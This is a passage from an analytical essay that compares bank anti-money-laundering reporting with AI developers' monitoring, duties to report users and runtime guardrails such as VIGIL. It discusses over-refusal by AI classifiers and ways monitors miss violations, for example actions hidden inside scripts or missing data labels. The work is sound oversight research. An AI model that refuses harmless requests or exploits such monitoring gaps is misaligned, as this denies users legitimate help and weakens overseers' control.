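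The 65% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 79 cases the analysts escalated. In a real queue where one alert in 25 leads to a report, a program that closed every alert would agree with the bank's final decision about 96% of the time but miss every case the bank reported. A bank testing a model on its own alerts should therefore measure agreement separately for the cases its analysts escalated and those they closed.

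A model can also agree with an analyst and still be wrong. Taktile (2026), a vendor that tested AI agents on searches for damaging news about businesses, found that an agent's results were 83% consistent across identical runs. It described this variation as on par with the disagreement among senior compliance analysts over the same cases. A second analyst might have disagreed with the first on some of the 24 cases that every model failed.

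Bretton AI, which made L1 AML Bench, sells AI compliance services to banks. In a product announcement about nine months earlier, Bretton AI (2026) wrote that AI workflows "excel" at repetitive first-line reviews, while complex second-line cases needed an experienced investigator. Poor scores for general-purpose models could help the company sell its own specialised agents. A bank would learn more from a test by someone who doesn't sell such products, in which several analysts judged each case independently.

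### Review at AI developers

AI developers face the same staffing limit when they send flagged conversations to people for review. If *r* reviewers each handle *k* conversations a day and users hold *N* conversations a day, the monitor can flag at most *rk*/*N* of them without creating a backlog. Twenty reviewers who each read 100 conversations a day could cover 2,000, or 0.02% of ten million. Anthropic's final classifier system refused 0.05% of queries, which would mean 5,000 cases a day even if each conversation held a single query. A threshold that is acceptable for automatic refusals can therefore flag more conversations than people can review.

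Using a second model to review alerts raises the limit on how many can be checked, because a developer can add computing power much faster than it can train staff. Anthropic could therefore let its probe send 5.5% of traffic for another check. But L1 AML Bench suggests that a capable model with the right facts can still misjudge a case. A second model with similar training may well make the same mistakes as the first. If it sees the first model's score, it may lean towards that score, as the bank's investigators did. A developer can check for this by hiding the score in a random sample of cases and comparing those decisions with the ones made when the score was shown.

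Review after the event allows more time for each case. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, distinguishes safeguards that act during use from later monitoring and account enforcement. A classifier that may have to stop a reply halfway through has only the text so far. A reviewer deciding whether to close an account can look for a pattern in the user's other conversations, much as a second-line investigator reads a customer's history.

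The reviewer needs that history because a flag includes little of it. For example, to judge a request for code that exploits a software flaw, the reviewer needs to know the account's access tier and, ideally, to have some evidence of who owns the target.

Reviewing an agent's actions requires different context. Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode in which a classifier judges some of the agent's actions in place of the user. If the agent is about to cancel twelve computing jobs, the command looks the same whether the user asked it to cancel all twelve or only the two that had failed, so the classifier also needs to see the user's request. Similarly, a reviewer would need the event trace to tell whether the customer or the bank's agent decided to make three withdrawals of $8,000. Without it, the bank might file a report on a customer for its own agent's decision.

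Collecting more context reduces users' privacy. When violations are rare, reviewers who read whole flagged conversations will mostly be reading the private affairs of innocent people. A second model can read the conversations first and pass on only the cases it cannot clear, but then no person will see the violations it clears by mistake. If a developer has agreed to delete conversations after processing them, a reviewer may receive a flag without any conversation history.

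## How penalties shape what gets reported

An analyst who has read the nurse's whole file may still not know why she deposited $7,000 three times. If the bank reports her and she is innocent, it has wasted the time it took to write the report, but if it clears her and a court later convicts her of laundering, a regulator may fine it. Banks that fear being fined therefore report weakly suspicious cases to protect themselves, a practice known as defensive filing.

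In what he describes as the first formal analysis of money-laundering enforcement, Takáts built an economic model of this choice. He used it to show that heavy fines can make banks report so much that the reports become useless, a problem he calls "crying wolf".

### The model

The model follows a single transaction. The probability that it is laundering, before anyone has looked at it, is the base rate *b*. The bank can pay *m* to monitor the transaction, and it then receives a signal that is either high or low. Laundering produces a high signal with probability *d*, and a legal transaction produces a low signal with the same probability, so *d* measures the signal's precision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of laundering after each signal:

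after a high signal: *q*₁ = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)]

after a low signal: *q*₀ = *b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)*d*]

With a base rate of 1% and a precision of 90%, 10,000 transactions divide as follows.

| Signal | Laundering | Legal | Chance of laundering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Low | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |

Most high-signal transactions are still legal, but they are about 74 times as likely to be laundering as low-signal ones.

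The bank next decides whether to file a report, which costs it *c*. The government learns whether the bank filed, but not which signal the bank received, and then chooses an investigation effort *I*, the probability that it discovers the truth. The effort costs *kI*², so each further increase in that probability costs more than the last. If prosecuting a launderer is worth *V* to society, the best effort for a transaction with probability *q* of being laundering is *I* = *qV*/(2*k*).

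Suppose *V*/2*k* is 6, an invented number like the dollar amounts below. If the bank reports only high signals, the government's effort is 50% for reported transactions and about 0.67% for unreported ones. The government then catches about 45 of the 100 launderers.

The bank gains nothing from these prosecutions, so the government has to give it a reason to monitor and report. In the model, the government fines the bank an amount *F* when it prosecutes a launderer whom the bank did not report. There is no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

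This fine can be too low or too high. A bank that doesn't monitor cannot report anything, and it risks a fine for every launderer the government catches. Monitoring removes that risk for the launderers who produce high signals, but the bank has to pay for the monitoring and the reports. The fine therefore has to be at least:

(*m* + *c* × share of high signals) / (*b* × *d* × *I*₀)

Here *I*₀ is the effort the government puts into unreported transactions. The upper limit comes from the low-signal transactions. If the bank leaves one of these unreported, it expects to lose *q*₀ × *I*₀ × *F*. It will prefer to report the transaction once that amount is greater than *c*, which happens when the fine exceeds:

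*c* / (*q*₀ × *I*₀)

If monitoring costs $1 per transaction and a report costs $100, the bank behaves as the government wants for any fine between about $195,000 and $13.3 million. Above $13.3 million, it reports all 10,000 transactions. A reported transaction then has a 1% chance of being laundering, which is what the government would have assumed without the bank's help.

The government can no longer tell which transactions deserve more effort. Its best response is to put 6% effort into each, which catches six launderers instead of 45. Even if it spent as much on investigations as before, it would catch only about 16. With no fines, the bank would not monitor, so the government would know just as little and would also catch six. An excessive fine is therefore worse than none in this model, because it adds the cost of 10,000 useless reports without catching more launderers.

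### Lower fines and a fee for reporting

Takáts's first remedy is to reduce fines. He also suggests a safe harbour, in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well for some period. In his model, fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more, which already makes a missed case riskier for the bank. In the example, if the harm rose by half, both limits on the fine would fall by a third. Takáts concludes that the US Patriot Act of 2001, which raised fines after the September 11 attacks, may have been an understandable mistake.

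His other remedy is a fee for each report. Every unnecessary report makes the others less informative, and the fee would charge the bank for some of that harm. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change what banks report. The fee matters more as reports become cheaper to produce.

| Cost of a report | Fines at which the bank reports only high signals |
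| --- | --- |
| $100 | $195,000 to $13.3 million |
| $1 | $18,300 to $133,000 |
| $0.10 | None |

When a report costs a bank $100, a $1 million fine gets it to monitor transactions and report selectively. If software cuts the cost to $1, the same fine makes the bank report everything. At ten cents no fine works, because any fine large enough to make monitoring worthwhile also makes the bank report everything. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would probably lower reporting costs. Language models that draft the narrative of a suspicious activity report could lower them much further. A fee on each report would offset this, but it would also discourage useful reports, so the minimum fine would have to rise with it.

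The model simplifies real reporting. A SAR contains a narrative, amounts and names, which an agency can use to rank the reports itself. Supervisors also mostly judge whether a bank had a sound process, not whether it missed a particular launderer. Takáts replies that the test of a process is ultimately whether it catches the transactions that later look suspicious. The U.S. Bank case partly supports him, since the bank capped its alerts and investigators measured the damage by counting the reports it should have filed.

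### Evidence from the United States, Italy and the Netherlands

Takáts compared his predictions with US data. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to stay out of trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

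These trends fit the model, but they don't establish that fines caused the fall in prosecutions. Investigators had other priorities after September 2001, and Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence. He also had no group of similar banks with lower fines to compare. He presents his policy proposals as suggestions for debate because the evidence is scattered.

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. The researchers measured how much more reporting changed at the inspected banks, which removes any trend that affected both groups. Inspections led banks to file more reports. The increase came mainly from inspections after which the authorities took some action, and it included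 high-risk reports as well as low-quality ones.

This is good evidence that pressure from supervisors doesn't always make reports less informative. It is consistent with Takáts's model, in which fines improve reporting until they become excessive, because the Italian banks may have been below that point. Gara and colleagues also treated every official response, from a reprimand letter to a request for a fine, as the same kind of action, so their result cannot show what very large fines do. All four researchers worked at the Bank of Italy or its financial intelligence unit, the two bodies whose inspections they were assessing.

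A later Italian study reached a less favourable conclusion. In 2009, Italy moved from standard criteria for suspicion to a risk-based approach, in which banks judge each customer themselves. The aim was to reduce unnecessary reports. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examined reports from 2009 to 2012 and concluded that false reports had probably increased while missed cases had decreased. It inferred the decrease from a theoretical model because missed cases could not be observed.

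Unlike Takáts's model, theirs includes a person's decision whether to launder money. Suppose banks report 90% of launderers and 10% of innocent customers. Laundering then raises a person's chance of being reported by 80 percentage points. If banks report everybody, laundering doesn't raise that chance, so the threat of a report no longer deters anyone. This makes over-reporting look even more harmful, but the model assumes that an innocent person who is reported faces the same expected punishment as a guilty one. In practice, investigators drop many false reports before anyone is punished, so some deterrence would remain.

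The two Italian studies are compatible. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues looked at the whole system after a change in the rules, while Gara and colleagues looked at inspections of individual banks. False reports could have risen across the country even as inspections led individual banks to find more real cases.

The Netherlands and the United States also adopted a risk-based approach. A 2009 comparison by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden, summarised in both Italian studies, found that Dutch banks then filed better reports and fewer unnecessary ones, while US banks mainly filed more. Dutch supervisors relied on educating banks, and US supervisors on harsh sanctions. This is what Takáts would predict, though the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of fines. Together, the studies suggest that supervisors can get better reports by checking banks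 and telling them what to improve, but provide little support for ever larger fines.

### Leads and records

US reports have multiplied since Takáts wrote. Banks and other firms filed fewer than 700,000 SARs in 2004 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. Whether the increase has made the reports less useful depends on how investigators use them.

Law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4% of currency transaction reports (CTRs) from 2014 to 2023, according to a 2024 GAO study. We can infer little about defensive filing from this figure, because financial institutions must file CTRs on ordinary cash transactions whether or not they suspect anything.

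Use of the reports is high when measured per investigation. The US tax authority's criminal investigators searched them in 94% of their cases in 2025. A search doesn't show that the investigator found anything helpful, but investigators with limited time would be unlikely to keep searching a database that never helped. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a filing. That figure covers every type of report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, including CTRs, although some commentators attribute it to SARs alone.

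In Takáts's model, the government uses reports as leads to decide whom to investigate. Crying wolf is a serious problem for leads because each extra report leaves investigators less attention for the others. An investigator who already has a name uses the reports as records. She searches for that name, so millions of reports on other people do not get in her way. If banks reported every customer, the existence of a report would no longer be a reason for suspicion, but the accounts and amounts listed in it could still help her.

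The US system therefore seems to work better as a store of records for investigators to search later than as a way of alerting them to crime. The records may be useful, but that is a weaker justification for the burden on banks and customers. The government would have to defend keeping secret files on millions of people on the grounds that a few of them may matter later.

### Closing the account

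The bank in Takáts's model can either report a customer or not report. A real bank can also close the customer's account. It must still report any past activity that meets the legal test, but closing the account prevents future trouble from that customer and so reduces the number of decisions for which a regulator could later blame the bank.

A bank that closes an account loses only the profit from that customer. Suppose it earns $100 a year from the nurse's account, and each review of her alerts costs $40. Three alerts a year make the account unprofitable, even if every analyst who reviews them believes she is innocent. The bank would tolerate the same three alerts from a company that earns it $50,000 a year. Banks are therefore most likely to close the accounts of customers who bring in little profit and make unusual payments, such as small cash businesses or people who send money to relatives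 in high-risk countries.

Closing accounts can also make launderers harder to catch. A launderer whose account is closed can open another at a bank that knows nothing about her. The first bank is safer, but the records of her payments are now split between two banks. Innocent customers whose accounts are closed also have to find another bank, and because the law keeps SARs secret, they may never learn why.

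Blanket refusal is the nearest equivalent in AI. A developer that expects blame for harmful answers, but none for unhelpful ones, has a reason to refuse anything close to a forbidden subject. Each refusal does the developer little harm and mostly hurts the person who needed the answer, such as a chemistry teacher or nurse. Competition limits this, since users can leave. Anthropic could not have sold its first prototype classifier, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. But competition protects small groups, such as toxicologists, much less, because the company would barely notice if they left. Developers can count refusals of harmless requests in tests, so a regulator could ask for that number along with the number of harmful answers. A bank would have more trouble producing the equivalent figure, because it doesn't know which of the customers it dropped were innocent.

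### The Tumbler Ridge account

In 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It did not tell the police about the account. After the killings, OpenAI changed its threshold for contacting the police.

OpenAI had done what a bank does when it closes an account, but without a bank's duty to file a report. The ban ended the use of that account but did not warn anyone who might have been in danger. In hindsight, the decision not to contact the police looks like a clear mistake, but a fair judgment also depends on how many users OpenAI had banned over similar conversations who never hurt anyone. Reporting all of them would have been easy if there were ten, but the police could not have seriously investigated 50,000.

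The case led to demands for new laws. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to create accountability for AI. Days later, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026). If the chatbot did coach the attacker, a duty to report users would address only part of the problem, because the developer would also have to correct the model.

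### Arguments about a duty to report users

The main argument for a legal duty is that employees of a private company should not decide alone whether to warn the police. They may worry about bad publicity or losing customers who value privacy, and different companies will set different thresholds. A public body could also combine reports from several companies, as FinCEN does for banks. This matters because a user banned by one chatbot company can switch to another.

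The privacy objection applies earlier, when companies search for dangerous users. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues that identifying them would almost inevitably mean analysing private conversations. Canada's earlier online harms proposals drew heavy criticism in 2021 for suggesting proactive monitoring and quick reports to the police. OpenAI found and banned the account, so it must already have had some way of detecting misuse. For a company like that, the duty would mostly change what happens after detection, but it could change much more for companies that do not monitor. People who talk to a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts might also stop if they expected a report, including some who would have calmed down by talking.

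Takáts's model applies to these reports more directly than to most bank reports, because police trying to prevent an attack need leads before it happens, and a record that becomes useful three years later comes too late. The base rate is also far lower. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a classifier correctly identifies 99% of those who are and 99% of those who aren't. Only about one in 10,000 of the users it flags would be planning an attack. Human reviewers could remove most of the others, but a company that faced large fines for a missed attacker would be tempted to report many users whom its reviewers found only slightly worrying.

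False reports would also do more damage than false SARs. An innocent bank customer usually never learns that her bank reported her. But police who receive a report of a planned shooting may come to the user's door, and a frightened or mentally ill person could be hurt in the encounter.

A badly drafted duty could instead lead to too little monitoring. In Takáts's model, a bank that doesn't monitor can still be fined for a launderer it missed, which is why monitoring is worth the cost. If a law required AI companies to report only what they already knew, a company could avoid both the work and the risk of a fine by not monitoring. Banks cannot do this because supervisors separately require them to monitor. A legislature that wanted reports from AI companies would have to decide openly whether to require monitoring as well.

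Reports could go to a triage body instead of directly to the police. Financial intelligence units already do this job for reports of suspected money laundering. In Italy, banks report to the unit, which dismisses the reports it considers unfounded and passes the rest to the judicial authorities. A similar office for AI could employ people trained in assessing threats and mental illness, check whether several companies had reported the same person, and forward only the most serious cases.

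This would protect the police from most false reports, but the triage office would still receive them in large numbers unless the law limited what companies sent. The financial record suggests some limits. Supervisors could judge a company by whether its review process is sound, and fine only companies that ignore clear threats or have no real process. A fee per report would discourage careless filing, but charging a company to warn of a possible murder would be hard to defend. Feedback on the quality of its reports, which banks have rarely had, may be a better tool. The office would also need to delete reports it had dismissed, because an archive of innocent people's conversations with chatbots would be far more intrusive than an archive of their cash deposits.

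### What Canada and US states have done

Canada has not adopted a duty to report dangerous users to the police. The government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026 and resisted pressure after Tumbler Ridge to make police reports mandatory (Geist, 2026). It chose disclosure instead, as Geist had recommended.

The Parliament of Canada's bill, the *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), would require each operator of a regulated chatbot to submit a digital safety plan to a new commission. The plan would have to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone. An operator with no such criteria could therefore say so and still comply with that requirement. An operator that had notified the police would have to give the number of notifications, the agencies it contacted and the circumstances, but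 the public version of the plan would leave out the circumstances.

These figures would help establish how common such cases are, which a legislature would need to know before designing a duty. But publishing them could also push the company to report too many users. After an attack, journalists would look up how many users the company had reported, and if the number was low, the company would look careless even if its decisions had been sound. Reporting too many would not cause comparable embarrassment. The plan would be more useful if it also had to include the number of notifications that turned out to be justified, but the police would have to supply that information.

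The bill also requires the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This helps a person in danger without involving the police. It also risks over-enforcement, because an operator may face a penalty for failing to interrupt but not for interrupting a novelist who is writing a murderer's lines.

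An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions makes a broader version of this argument, warning that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of a company's gross global revenue would lead AI companies to monitor more and disclose more to the police. Takáts's model supports the concern about large penalties for missed cases, but under the bill companies could not be penalized for failing to notify the police. The penalties would affect operators' interruptions and refusals more directly than their police reports.

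That could change without another act of Parliament. The new commission would have power to issue guidance on when services should contact law enforcement, as GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* points out. Guidance is weaker than a legal duty, but companies that fear the commission may treat it as one, as US banks did with FinCEN's suggestion about continuing suspicious activity. Any guidance may take a while. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition member who said the government itself estimated that it would need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the commission and have it issue regulations or guidance.

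In early December 2026 the bill was still before a House of Commons committee. The minister responsible said he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*, 2026). MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to take up amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Most of the debate has been about the bill's age limit for social media accounts and its definition of hate speech.

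Canada already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material, and Bill C-34 would require chatbot operators to describe how they comply. The reporting duty is closer to the CTR than to the SAR because the material is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent conversation is only weak evidence of a future crime. If Parliament turned the bill's disclosure wording into a duty to report, companies would have to report whenever they had reasonable grounds to suspect a *risk* that somebody will commit violence. This very low threshold would probably cover many people who are angry, ill or writing fiction.

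New York and California have focused their chatbot laws on children. A New York law signed in October 2026 bans companion chatbots from using a dozen features with people under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit. These laws regulate the chatbot's behaviour, which developers can test and correct in advance, but a duty to report users depends on predicting what a person will do, a kind of judgement that banks have found difficult even with decades of practice.

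## Blocking an action before it happens

A bank that has to stop a transaction must decide before the money moves, whereas one that only has to report it has time to review the case first. A mistake in deciding whether to stop a payment also harms someone at once. A tenant may lose her flat because her payment was wrongly refused, and a wrongly allowed payment may be impossible to recover. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) describes this difference for instant payments. Banks usually report suspicions after a payment, but they must complete sanctions checks before it, within ten seconds.

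A control can be a hard block, which stops the action outright, or a soft warning, which the user can override. Two trading failures show why that choice matters, and why it matters where the firm puts the control.

### Limits on orders to an exchange

Brokers have even less time than banks because their software can trade more than a thousand times a second. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, adopted the market access rule for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The rule requires these brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

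The broker sets the limits, so the rule requires judgement at that stage and only arithmetic afterwards. A badly chosen limit can make the control useless. Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations* describes a firm that disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. According to the SEC, the firm had set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective".

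Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had many controls but none at the point where it sent orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure on 1 August 2012 to its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them out. That day the router began using new code that reused a software flag for an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. A technician had installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, so the flag reactivated Power Peg on the eighth.

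Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and did not retest Power Peg, so the eighth server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

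Knight checked orders before they entered the router but did not compare them with the orders coming out. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades were accumulating, but had not connected that limit to the router. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen raised no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged on busy days. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

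Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so technicians searched for the fault while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. A limit on the firm's total position that shut off the router automatically would have ended the incident without anyone having to find the cause first. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

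### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. But the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index, each worth over $7,600, instead of the field for dollars. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. One field on the screen should have shown that total, but a price feed was down and the software used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader.

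The software then displayed 711 warnings in one box, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, counted 65 warnings about hard blocks. The rest were soft, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA set out what happened to the basket:

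| Stage | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system sold the shares gradually, so it had sold only $1.4 billion worth when the trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders, 14 minutes after entering them. A major index of European shares had meanwhile fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million.

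The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value, but they applied to each order separately. One had a limit of $2 billion per order, which was above the average order value of about $1.3 billion. Citigroup's New York desk also had a $4 billion hard block on the value of a whole basket. London had no such block, although New York had introduced its own nine years earlier. The New York limit would have cancelled the entire basket, and it was almost 70 times the size of the intended trade, so it would rarely have interfered with normal work.

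London did have a soft warning for baskets above $100 million, but it was at the bottom of the list. Because the price data was missing, the warning showed only that the software could not find the total. A control that cannot calculate the number it needs should block the order until someone supplies that number.

Showing fewer warnings might not have stopped the order. The 711 had one cause, so a single line giving the total would have been clearer, but the final box did give the total and the trader still accepted it. Someone who is sure they entered the right order probably treats a confirmation box as a formality. A better soft warning would make the trader retype the order's value or send the order to a colleague who had not made the mistake. Even then, soft warnings suit orders that are unusual but plausible, and no trader on that desk needed to be able to approve a $196 billion sale.

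Staff monitoring also failed. One team did not react to 284 alerts about large orders, and another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The second team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

An AI agent that had misunderstood its task would judge all 711 warnings by that same misunderstanding, as the trader did, even though it would not tire of reading them. So letting the agent override a warning is reasonable only where a mistake would do little harm.

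### When there is no time to check a name

Sanctions screening compares the names of the payer and the payee with lists of people whose money banks must freeze. Names can be spelled several ways, especially when they come from another alphabet, so the software has to flag near matches as well as exact ones. Many innocent people have a name close to one on a list. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) notes that screening each payment flags a very high number of transfers, the large majority of which turn out not to involve anyone under sanctions.

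With an ordinary transfer, staff have until the next business day to check a possible match by comparing a date of birth or address. An instant payment must arrive within ten seconds at any hour, so banks rejected possible matches instead of reviewing them. The European Commission listed these rejections among four reasons why only about 11% of euro transfers were instant at the end of 2021.

The European Union responded by requiring banks to compare all their customers with its lists, instead of screening each instant payment against those lists. Banks must do this at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the lists. The payer's bank and the payee's bank each check their own customers, so the checks cover both ends of the payment. Staff can also resolve a false match once, without a ten-second deadline, instead of every time the customer sends money.

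The change applies only to EU measures that freeze the assets of named people and organisations or forbid making funds available to them. It also makes the daily check more important. If a bank's customer screening missed most of the list, as Starling's did, its instant payments would have no second check against that list.

A bank could use the same approach for an AI agent. Staff could check each payee when the customer first adds it, and the guardrail would then only need to confirm that a payment goes to an approved payee.

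### Checking tool calls with VIGIL

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. A guardrail can hold a call while checking it. For example, under a rule close to one in Mavračić's policy card, the agent may send £1,000 or more to a new payee only after a bank employee has approved that payment. Like the consent rule for marketing emails, this rule depends on an earlier event.

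*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for rules of this kind. The guardrail records each call as an event with an action, named details, an outcome and part of the output. Its rule language has six main forms.

| Form | Requirement | Example for a payments agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absence | An event never happens | No payment to a blocked account |
| Precedence | One event happens only after another | No large payment before approval |
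| Response | One event is always followed by another | A receipt after every payment |
| Bounded response | The second event follows within a set number of steps | A log entry within two steps |
| Resolution | The final version of something passes a check | A check of the last draft of a payment list |
| Until | After a trigger, an event may not happen until another occurs | After a fraud warning, no payments until staff clear it |

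VIGIL can block a call that breaks an absence or precedence rule. It judges obligations that depend on a later step when the run ends, which is too late to prevent anything. The payment rule is a precedence rule and, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
prec( send_payment, payee = new, size = large, reference = x ;
      approve_payment, reference = x )
```

The variable *x* requires both events to have the same payment reference, so an employee's approval of one payment does not allow another. The published language can test whether values are equal, belong to a set or match a text pattern, but it cannot compare the sizes of numbers or add them. The bank's own code would therefore have to label payments of £1,000 or more as large and add up the three $8,000 withdrawals in the structuring example.

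Suppose an employee has approved payment 811, and the agent now tries to send £2,500 to a new payee as payment 812. VIGIL passes two things to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. One is the list of recorded facts. The other is the rule, written as a condition on every event *e*:

if *e* is a large payment to a new payee, then some earlier event *e*′ is an approval and reference(*e*′) = reference(*e*)

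The only approval has reference 811, so the facts and the rule cannot both be true. The solver traces the contradiction to the condition for payment 812, and VIGIL then blocks that call. A simple loop over the events could produce the same result, because all the facts are known. The solver's practical advantage is that one procedure handles every form of rule and also identifies the offending call.

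Missing data would cause problems here, as it did at Citigroup. VIGIL treats a condition as false when the detail it checks is missing. If the bank's code failed to label a payment's size, VIGIL would not count the payment as large and would let it through without approval. A safer rule would require approval for every payment to a new payee unless the code has labelled it as small.

### How well VIGIL worked

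Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded agent runs, of which 72 broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which check each call as the agent proposes it, and with the language model Claude Opus 4.6, which read the whole run.

| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
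| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The researchers chose and labelled these runs themselves, and many of the violations depended on earlier events, which VIGIL is designed to handle. On two public benchmarks where a single call usually revealed the violation, VIGIL barely beat the best alternative. It therefore seems most useful for rules about the order of events.

If VIGIL stopped one harmless run in ten, and one run in 1,000 broke a rule, about 99% of the runs it stopped would be harmless, which would make it hard to use. Some false alarms occurred because the language model that turns the written policy into VIGIL's rules made mistakes. In one case, a policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving one appointment. A person could correct that rule before use. The missed violations are harder to fix because some happened inside a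 script. One script saved a file without the required encryption and deleted the original, but VIGIL recorded only that the agent had run the script.

VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average, including 0.27 seconds for the solver's check. Translating the policy took most of the rest, and a bank could do that in advance. The check is fast enough for an instant payment but would be far too slow for Knight's router, where a running total and a fixed limit would be better.

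Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 tasks that used published add-ons for agents. It raised 44 alerts, of which they confirmed 34 as violations. In one case, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. As at Knight, each request could look normal while the total was out of control. The tests used harmless stand-ins for outside programs, so they did not measure how blocking affects real work.

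### Scoring the next step

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a more general way to describe such rules. They define each policy *j* as a function:

π*ⱼ*(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P* is the path of steps it has taken so far, *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is information the organisation shares across all its agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must give the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision.

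For the payment rule, Σ would include the customer's known payees. When the agent proposes payment 812, the function finds a new payee, an amount above £1,000 and no approval for that payment in *P*, so it returns 1. The guardrail can then pass the action, block it or "steer" it, for instance by pausing to ask an employee. If the employee approves, the approval becomes part of the path, the function returns 0, and the payment goes ahead.

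In Kaptein and colleagues' example of an approval policy, any human approval on the path is enough, so an approval for payment 811 would also allow payment 812. VIGIL's shared reference prevents this.

Σ allows rules that need information from more than one trace. For example, if the agent books one withdrawal in each of three conversations, the bank can keep the customer's total in Σ. The total has to update before the next decision. Otherwise, two agents that each book $6,000 at the same moment might both read a total of zero. Kaptein and colleagues warn that their company's software, which follows this design, may miss violations when many agents act at once.

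They combine the scores of all policies into one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − π*ₙ*)

The combined score is the probability of at least one violation if the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 5% produce a combined score of 40%. If all ten react to the same fact, such as a foreign payee, the true probability could be close to 5%, and the guardrail would stop a payment even though no single policy's score was high enough to stop it.

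The paper reports no experiments, and the company's software treats its scores as ratings of severity, not measured probabilities. Until somebody compares the scores with real violations, a threshold of 40% has no clear meaning. This problem matters less for the payment rule, which returns only 0 or 1. Kaptein and colleagues expect most practical policies to be simple tests of that kind.

### Hard blocks and decisions for a person

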